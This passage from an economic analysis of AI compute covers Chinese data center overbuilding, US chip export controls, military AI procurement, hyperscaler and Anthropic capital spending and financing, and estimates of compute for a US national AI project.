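### Data centers without enough customers

Much of this spending produced little useful computing at first. Caiwei Chen reported in *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) that Chinese developers had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. Local media estimated that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. In July 2025, Reuters reported that utilization was only 20–30% and that the government planned a national network to sell the surplus.

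Local officials wanted a new source of growth as the property market collapsed, and they could announce a data center quickly. Some projects had no experienced operator, and others were too far from customers or were built to train models when developers increasingly needed fast responses for users. This resembles Niskanen's bureaus more than an arms race, because officials gained from the size of a project whether or not anyone used it.

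A data center that is busy a quarter of the time delivers a quarter as much compute per dollar as one that is always busy. Forecasts that convert Chinese state spending into compute at the best companies' prices could therefore be too high by a factor of two or more. But the reports date from 2025, and demand has grown a lot since, so operators of idle centers with modern chips may have found customers. Old or mismatched chips are harder to use.

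### What Chinese officials say they want

China's 2017 national AI plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. It set targets for the size of the AI industry and a goal for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. That August, the government's "AI Plus" plan called for AI agents and similar tools to reach 90% adoption by 2030.

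These goals combine security, independence and growth, which call for different spending. The adoption target favors cheap models that many people can use and doesn't require the world's largest training run. Pursuing self-reliance could reduce China's compute in the short run. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Those chips are generally slower and have worse software than Nvidia's, so the government was accepting less compute per dollar in return for independence.

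### Why money may not be China's limit

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added the fast memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it said it would also allow sales of the more powerful H200.

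Chinese factories can't easily fill the gap because the Netherlands doesn't let its manufacturer ASML sell them the most advanced lithography machines. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher. xAI has over 500,000 chips at its Colossus 2 site alone, most of them much faster than Huawei's.

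Under these conditions, an extra billion dollars of demand mostly raises the price of chips or takes them from another Chinese buyer. A government that values AI three times as much as a company does would outbid the company but add little to the total supply of compute. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip restrictions and had never been money. The state can increase supply by building factories, which is the Big Fund's purpose, but that takes years.

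Chinese developers had partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 made this harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all.

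Moonshot's estimate describes a developer that could apparently pay for chips but might not be able to get them. The estimate also serves Moonshot's interest in telling the Chinese government that the company needs help, and smuggling, weak enforcement or better algorithms could shorten the delay. Even so, the estimate suggests that forecasters should model China with a limit on chips as well as on spending, and that changes in US policy can matter more than changes in China's budget.

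### Militaries mostly buy their AI

Armed forces in both countries generally get their most capable models from companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened a website where its staff could use commercial models, starting with Google's. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* summarizes a fiscal 2027 request of more than $1.5 billion to give more military users access to Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps commanders analyze intelligence and choose targets.

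China's armed forces also buy much of their AI from private companies. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 to estimate that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies. Public contracts exclude the most secret work, so the true figure may be higher. Military researchers have also adapted open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that some had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama.

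Militaries can buy AI cheaply because other customers pay for most of its development. The four Pentagon contracts total at most $800 million, less than 1% of the $100 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached by July 2026. A military that provides a share q of a developer's revenue would have to pay 1/q times as much to support the same work alone, or 100 times as much if its share is 1%.

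As long as militaries buy AI this way, frontier progress depends on commercial returns. If companies cut their training budgets because revenue fell short of expectations, military customers would get slower progress, however much they valued AI. A military could pay for the next model itself, but replacing OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget alone would cost more than 60 times the value of the four contracts.

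The main argument for states building their own AI is control. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A ministry in such a dispute can switch suppliers if another company has a model nearly as good. Owning data centers also helps with physical security. Clancy and Naugle cite Iranian drone attacks on data centers as an example of how countries might weaken a rival's AI.

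A military can control its hardware without training frontier models. It could run a company's model in its own secure data center and add secret data as the last step. Militaries already do something similar with aircraft and explosives, where much of the supply chain is open and only the last steps are secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controlled nearly every step. AI would follow the nuclear path if the trained model were itself the weapon, or if one more training run could give a country a decisive advantage.

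### What secrecy hides

The only public explanation of the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" is a promise to speed up "disruptive capabilities". The intelligence agencies reveal even less, publishing only two totals for their fiscal 2026 request of about $115 billion. A tenth of that request would be $11.5 billion, enough for a cluster of nearly 300 megawatts at the usual $40 billion per gigawatt.

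A cluster of that size would be hard to hide completely, since it needs tens of thousands of chips, a large building and as much electricity as a city. But from outside it would look like any other data center, and a government could also rent part of a commercial one. A government can therefore hide who uses the compute and why more easily than it can hide the compute itself. Forecasters who estimate global compute from chip sales will probably count most secret clusters but may attribute them to companies.

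Unclassified budgets have gaps as well. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law funded broad purposes and specific weapons without the usual explanatory statement linking each provision to a budget line. That makes it hard to check later what the money bought. In China, neither the official defense budget nor most local budgets have a separate line for AI.

The most a government could secretly spend on AI depends on how much it can spend without seeking approval. Either country could plausibly hide a few billion dollars a year. A US program as large as Apollo's peak, about $120 billion a year, would exceed the published intelligence budget request, and at least some members of Congress would have to help conceal it.

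### Will governments take over after the Shenzhen talks?

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, including a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account included a call to keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement.

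The talks could make state-led development more likely, because they show that both leaders now treat advanced AI as a matter between governments. An agreement with real limits would require each side to know what its own companies were training. If the talks fail, each leader could cite the other's refusal as a reason to race. Clancy and Naugle expect arms races to become possible once leaders judge their own AI against an adversary's, although development has so far been mostly market-based.

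But agreement could also reduce the pressure to spend. The loss of a rival helped end the Super Collider, and a credible limit on both sides might have a similar effect. The two governments were discussing risks, but they agreed on no credible limit in Shenzhen, and the new rule on overseas data centers took effect the same month. As of December 3, Congress was considering even stricter chip controls, according to the Washington Sun.

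The stronger argument against a US takeover is that it isn't necessary yet. Companies are paying for larger clusters than the Pentagon requested, and the government can control much of what they do without funding them. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to turn off two models worldwide, cost the government almost nothing. In China, the state already directs credit, land and electricity toward AI, and full nationalization would not produce more advanced chips.

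Governments are therefore more likely to take control of AI development in the next few years than to become its main funders. Government control would matter for a compute forecast because a government that controls companies can also slow them down. There would be much stronger reason to expect state-funded scaling if Congress appropriated tens of billions of dollars a year for training, if the Pentagon began to reserve whole frontier clusters, or if private investment fell and the government replaced it.

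## Whether AI companies themselves stop when returns fall short

If AI companies would also keep building after returns fall short, a government that ignores profit is less unusual than most forecasts assume. AI companies now spend enough that it matters whether they would stop.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Together they spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

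| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

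The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. Wall Street analysts' average forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

In late 2025, Epoch AI (2025) put that year's investment in AI data centers at over $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP, compared with peaks of 0.8% for Apollo and 0.4% for the Manhattan Project. The 0.8% figure is closer to NASA's whole budget than to Apollo's share of it, but 1% is higher than either. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle to the four companies above and get 1.2% of GDP for 2025 and 2.4% for 2026. The October plans raise the 2026 figure to about 2.5%, roughly six times the peak for Apollo alone.

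That percentage compares worldwide spending with the GDP of one country. The Federal Reserve (2026) also notes that these companies' capital expenditure includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out data centers they lease. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related investment inside the United States and found that it was 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

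The two measures are easy to reconcile. The four companies spent about $133 billion that quarter, an annual rate of about $530 billion. Subtracting the $150 billion they spent in 2022, before the boom, and assuming that 70% of the rest stayed in the United States leaves about $270 billion, or 0.85% of GDP. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for the third quarter. These estimates are rough because they leave out smaller builders and count all growth in spending since 2022 as AI spending.

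OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so adding their budgets to these totals would count much of the same hardware twice. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is $50 billion. Anthropic's was on course to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even with no further growth, its 2026 total would be $21 billion.

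### The case for ordinary profit-seeking

The simplest explanation for this spending is that customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the same period, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

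Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter: their capital expenditure exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. They could still have been profitable, because a company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's life when it calculates profit. About 65% of Google's technical investment goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest to data centers that last seven to 40 years. A fast-growing company can therefore spend more cash than it brings in while making good investments.

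Lenders have also charged more where they bear more risk. Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic's financing describes a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for AI. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

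| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No, and repaid last |

The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% gives a rough idea of the risk that lenders see. Suppose that they would lose half their money in a default and that the higher rate only makes up for expected losses. The yearly chance of default, p, then satisfies

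1.085 × (1 − p/2) = 1.0575

which gives about 5% a year, or 23% over the five-year lease. The true expectation is probably lower, since lenders usually want extra pay for bearing risk at all.

This is fairly good evidence that somebody is checking whether the investment will pay off, but weaker evidence that lenders would fund Anthropic on its own merits, because only 13% of the money came without Broadcom's promise. Nobody knows whether they would have lent the other $30 billion without that promise, or at what interest rate.

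Google similarly backs about $15.2 billion in loans for five data centers that Anthropic will use. One of these loans still has an interest rate of 7.75%, probably because construction could run late and Google's backing is limited.

Vendor-backed financing resembles Kornai's soft budget constraint, but Broadcom's and Google's guarantees protect the lenders rather than Anthropic. Anthropic could still lose its chips and data centers in a default, so its managers have good reason to avoid one. A bigger problem is that the guarantees could fail when lenders need them most, because a collapse in demand for AI would also hurt Broadcom's and Google's own sales, which could leave them unable to pay.

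### Founders, missions and the fear of falling behind

Several people who set AI companies' spending can outvote ordinary shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held a narrow majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

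Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public share sale, describes an even more unusual arrangement. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single share that carries no right to profits.

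This structure lets Anthropic's leaders spend more or less than shareholders would like. A board that thought the next model too dangerous could refuse to pay for it, however profitable it looked. So m in the earlier formula may differ from 1, but a forecaster can't infer from the structure whether it is higher or lower.

Founders also tend to own large stakes in their companies. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Elon Musk will lose more money than anyone else if his very optimistic forecasts are wrong. That gives him a reason to be careful, though a very rich founder may care less about losing money than about falling behind competitors.

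Executives have said they would rather spend too much than too little. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Sam Altman went further in 2024, saying he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and eventually created more value than that for society.

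Pichai's remark is what a company that cares only about profit might say. Suppose it has to order chips before it knows how much demand there will be. Each surplus unit of capacity costs it c, and each missing unit costs it u in lost profit. In this textbook "newsvendor problem", average profit is highest when the company builds enough to cover demand with probability

u / (u + c)

If having too little capacity costs a company four times as much as having too much, it should build enough to meet demand 80% of the time. It would then usually have some spare capacity, and people would regularly accuse it of overbuilding. Altman's remark is harder to explain this way, because his test was value to society rather than to OpenAI's investors.

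Executives' statements to shareholders are also weak evidence of what they believe. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' quarterly comments and found none from Amazon or Google. Their executives talked about customers and growth, but they would do that whether or not they also hoped to build a superhuman machine. Even if those statements were sincere, a race could drive spending too high, since bidders in the dollar auction can overpay while wanting only money.

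### Michael Jensen and spare cash

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that companies overinvest because managers gain power and pay when their company grows. Managers are therefore reluctant to return cash to shareholders, even when they have run out of good projects. Jensen defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs, which is narrower than the accounting definition of whatever remains after capital expenditure.

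Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After prices jumped in the 1970s, oil companies had far more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling. They kept exploring and bought unrelated businesses, including a chain of department stores. Their share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration. Jensen proposed that companies take on debt, because a manager who owes interest can't spend the same money on expansion.

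This is in effect Niskanen's theory applied to companies. It fitted the big technology companies quite well while their older businesses produced more cash than they could use, but it fits OpenAI and Anthropic badly because they have had to persuade outsiders to fund their growth.

It also fits the large companies less well than it did a year ago. Epoch AI calculated that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. If those trends continued, the group's capital expenditure would overtake its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's would do so in early 2027 and Meta's around the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow sooner than that, though a fine and an unusual inventory bill contributed to Alphabet's.

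Companies that have used up their spare cash must raise more from investors. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. Jensen's argument implies that overinvestment should now become harder. However, the change is recent, and shareholders who object to the spending but can't outvote a founder can only sell their shares.

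Investors have begun to react to AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst day in its history, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Neither company cut its spending plans. It is unclear how much AI spending contributed to the falls, because both companies also missed analysts' forecasts and growth in Google's search business had slowed. Microsoft was also spending heavily but beat forecasts, and its shares rose about 4%.

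### Can investment show that AI will pay?

Wachter and Wachter asked how productive AI must be to justify the spending. They assumed that companies invest until the last dollar earns just its required return, and that a sudden jump in productivity before 2024 made a much larger stock of computing equipment worthwhile.

Their calculation starts from the $155 billion that five companies invested in 2022. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that investment only replaced it, they owned $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027, they are on course to invest $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor x, the desired stock also rises by x, and the companies must pay for the increase as well as four years of replacements:

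2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x)

This gives x = 2.7. For individual companies, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter expect the jump to add about five percentage points to US GDP growth by 2030, even if AI makes no further jumps. With two more jumps of the same size, which they consider possible, the figure is 58 points.

The result depends on companies requiring the same return as before, because only then does the required return cancel out of the model's calculation. Wachter and Wachter assume 15% a year. If companies became willing to accept less because they feared losing a race or wanted to build superintelligence, a smaller jump in productivity would explain the same investment. I calculated the table from their equations.

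| Return that companies now accept | Productivity jump that explains the spending |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 2.2 times |
| 5% | 1.7 times |
| 0% | 1.3 times |
| −4% | None |

A company content to break even would need only a 30% rise in productivity, instead of 170%. The investment data are consistent with either figure, so using them as evidence that companies seek profit would be circular.

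Wachter and Wachter acknowledge much of this. They write that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that each company may be investing to win a market that only one can have. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* makes the same criticism. The model also ignores any hope of a government bailout, which would make companies invest more. Cautious managers, or companies that limit supply to keep prices high, would instead invest less than AI's productivity justified.

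Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the productivity gains were probably real, even if they arrived late. She compared data center construction with the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid far too much cable but most of it eventually proved useful. But an AI chip that sits idle for five years loses most of its value.

### What would force a stop

The telecom boom also shows that private companies do stop investing. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that telecom investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, just before it collapsed, and that analysts expect the big cloud companies to spend about 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. Slok works for Apollo Global Management, an asset manager whose funds lead the lending for Anthropic's chips.

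Anthropic's results show how quickly even a very successful company's finances can change. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 144% in the second. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, mainly because of about $5 billion of short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge.

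Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. At the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion, $895 billion is 13 years of revenue. If revenue grew by half each year, Anthropic would take in that much in a little over four years, though it has other costs. The planned sale of shares would raise $56–63 billion, or about 7% of the commitments.

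Commitments of this kind make it harder for a company to stop spending when returns fall short. A company that decides in 2028 that compute no longer pays for itself may still have to buy it until 2030, unless it can renegotiate or goes bankrupt. Forecasters should therefore expect a delay between bad news and spending cuts, and the cuts may then be sudden.

A bad year at Anthropic would also affect other companies. Google, Amazon and others count on its commitments as part of their future revenue when they build. These companies also increasingly need outside money. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reported in July that the five largest spenders were turning to debt, share sales and large leases because their capital expenditure had outgrown the cash that once paid for it. A default by Anthropic could therefore both reduce their future revenue and make it harder for them to borrow.

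Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't stop AI companies. If Anthropic's chip loan cost 8.5% throughout instead of 5.75%, equal yearly payments over five years would rise by only about 8%, because most of each payment repays principal. A refusal to lend at any reasonable rate would matter much more. Lenders might refuse after a large default, or if Broadcom and Google reached the limit of what they could credibly guarantee.

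Even AI companies that don't care about profit will have to slow the growth of their compute unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the world total. Once they use most of it, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if worldwide capital expenditure on AI more than doubles each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP.

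### How to tell the two cases apart

While revenue grows quickly, a company that wants profit and one that wants to build superintelligence will both expand. Their behavior should differ if that growth slows.

| Event | Response of a profit-seeker | Response of a company with other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Demand disappoints for a year and chips sit idle | Stops ordering more | Keeps ordering |
| A leading rival drops out | Expands to win its customers | Slows down, if it mainly feared losing |
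| A rival offers a high price for its data center | Rents it out | Keeps it for training |
| Suppliers stop guaranteeing its loans | Builds only for customers who have signed contracts | Borrows at almost any rate |

In 2026 Musk's company xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Musk talks about superintelligence as much as anyone in the industry, yet xAI rented a large share of its compute to a competitor. But xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 at the time, so it may be using the rent to help fund its pursuit of superintelligence rather than giving it up.

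The closest precedent for the first event is Meta in 2022. Its shares fell by almost two-thirds that year, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg could have ignored them, but he laid off thousands of people, and Meta's capital expenditure fell from $31 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. He still protected virtual reality, the project he cared about most, and that division's losses grew from about $14 billion in 2022 to almost $18 billion in 2024.

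If that is a guide, a founder under pressure will cut total spending but protect frontier AI, so cuts in a company's capital expenditure will overstate the cuts to its largest training runs. Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan in October, although it says its Muse AI model is still too expensive to run at a profit and must become more than ten times as efficient. Amazon and Microsoft already have paying cloud customers. If demand weakened and Meta kept expanding, it would therefore be easier to attribute the expansion to Zuckerberg's beliefs than to customer orders.

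## How much computing power a national AI project would add

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that if the United States put its resources behind a single AI project, it could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and about two years ahead of the trend they expected. They assumed the project would have enough money and political support, and concentrated on physical limits.

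### Two routes to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first route starts from money. NASA's peak share of GDP, about 0.8%, is $244 billion a year in today's economy. Suppose the government spends that much for three years and then uses every chip for one 100-day run:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware. The bracketed sum covers three years of purchases, with performance per dollar rising 30% a year. A dollar of H100 hardware bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. Real training reaches about 40% of the chips' rated speed, and the final factor of 2 accounts for chips running twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If spending were 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, the result would be half as large.

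These prices work out to about $57,000 per H100, including non-hardware costs. That was realistic for 2025. According to Epoch AI, the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100.

The second route counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Berg and Ho valued the Nvidia hardware already in the United States at $99 billion after depreciation and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these came to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they said could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the same 40% utilization as in the first route, the figure should be lower:

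27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The correction does no harm to their headline, which was 2 × 10²⁹ anyway.

### New money and consolidation

Berg and Ho observe that $244 billion a year is about what US customers were already on course to pay Nvidia, so in their scenario the government mostly replaces private spending instead of adding to it. The gain comes from giving one organization control of chips that many companies would otherwise have bought.

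Their 500-fold increase is roughly the product of three factors. Ordinary growth of four times a year, the rate they use for comparison, would multiply the largest run by about 50 between Grok 3's release in February 2025 and the end of 2027. They estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, or about a year's growth. The remaining factor of about two has to come from giving a single run a larger share of the chips than a company would.

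Newer data support the consolidation estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the most of any developer. Adding Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI brings the total to 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's compute alone. Pooling every AI chip then operating in the United States, perhaps 11.5 million H100-equivalents, would have given 6.6 times OpenAI's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, increases of these sizes would otherwise take about 9 and 14 months.

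The share of chips that goes to one run matters just as much. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and final training runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. A normal year's final runs therefore use about 5% of a company's compute for the year, while a 100-day run on every chip uses 27%. OpenAI could have done such a run without government help, but it would have had to turn away its customers and stop its experiments. The chips it had at the end of 2025 could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 24 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run.

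### Twenty gigawatts instead of seven

Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They thought chips would run short before power, because developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027.

An H100 server with eight chips needs 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need 34 gigawatts, or 38 with the 10% that Berg and Ho add for cooling and other overheads. They get from there to 7.4 in two steps. Newer chips do more work per watt, which roughly halves the total, and then they multiply by the utilization rate:

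38 gigawatts × 0.4 / 2.05 ≈ 7.4 gigawatts

The first step is reasonable, but the second is probably a mistake. Utilization is low largely because chips spend time waiting for data, but they still draw much of their power then, and the power supply has to cover peak demand. Without the second step, the project needs about 18 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centers needed 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts. Chips bought in 2026 and 2027 should be more efficient, so 20 gigawatts is a sensible round number.

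No single site will have that much power by the end of 2027. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would have 3 or 4 gigawatts by then, enough for about a sixth of the chips.

Berg and Ho suggest that the government could requisition electricity from power plants near a large data center. To supply 7.4 gigawatts, it would have to take roughly 3% of the state's generating capacity at the Texas site they consider and 6% at the Pennsylvania site, on top of the power developers already plan. For 20 gigawatts, the shares would rise to 11% and 32%.

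A project that left the chips where they are would avoid most of this problem. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 need about 30 gigawatts at full load, and most of them are in American data centers with their own power. But the project would have to train one model across many sites. Epoch AI's judgment in its 2024 study of scaling limits was that fast enough links between data centers could support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more. Power is therefore a serious limit mainly for a government that insists on a single site, perhaps for security.

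### How much of the lead private companies have overtaken

Berg and Ho's budget of $244 billion a year for three years no longer looks exceptional. It totals $732 billion, which is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in 2026 alone, though not all of it on AI or in the United States.

Chip supply has also grown faster than estimated. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If both figures hold and installation takes three months, about 29 million H100-equivalents will be running in the United States at the end of 2026. Berg and Ho expected 27 million at the end of 2027.

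Prices have also fallen faster than Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, compared with their 30%. Two years at that rate would cut the full cost of an H100-equivalent from $57,000 to about $26,000 at the start of 2027. That estimate may be too low, because the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

The table applies the same 100-day calculation to each case.

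| Who uses the chips | Millions of H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| National project, from its budget (Berg and Ho, end of 2027) | 17 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| National project, from pooled chips (Berg and Ho, end of 2027) | 27 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |
| All US chips, end of 2026 | 29 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| All US chips, end of 2027, if growth continues | 77 | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |
| OpenAI alone, end of 2027, if it meets its forecast | 20 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
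| A new government buyer with $244 billion to spend in 2027 | 9.5 | 6.6 × 10²⁸ |

The OpenAI row is based on the company's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, taken here as 12, and on continued gains in efficiency. If the forecast is right, one company will have about three-quarters of the compute that Berg and Ho estimated for the whole national project, and at its recent growth rate it would match the project a few months later. Almost all of the two-year lead, measured by total compute, would be gone.

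If the US government started buying chips in 2027, it would end the year with half as many as OpenAI, even if it found enough sellers to spend its entire budget. It could get far ahead of OpenAI by pooling the AI chips already in the country for a single training run. If OpenAI gives its final training runs the usual 5% of its compute in 2027, they will total about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A 100-day run on every AI chip in the US would use about 33 times as much, a lead of roughly two years if training compute grows fivefold a year. But the government would have to shut down nearly every AI service in the country for those 100 days.

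The advantage of pooling also shrinks over time, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. All US chips together amounted to 6.6 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and the ratio will fall to 3.8 at the end of 2027, according to the table.

### Why twice the money buys less than twice the compute

When chip factories are already busy, a new buyer pushes up the price. Suppose that a 1% higher price leads manufacturers to supply ε% more chips. Total spending is price times quantity, so the quantity grows in proportion to

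spending^(ε/(1+ε))

Now let a government double total spending while private buyers keep their budgets fixed.

| ε | Increase in chips | Increase in price | Private buyers' loss of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% | 43% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 29% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 16% |

The last column shows how much the project crowds out companies. In the second row, the government's project looks large, but about three-quarters of its chips would otherwise have gone to companies.

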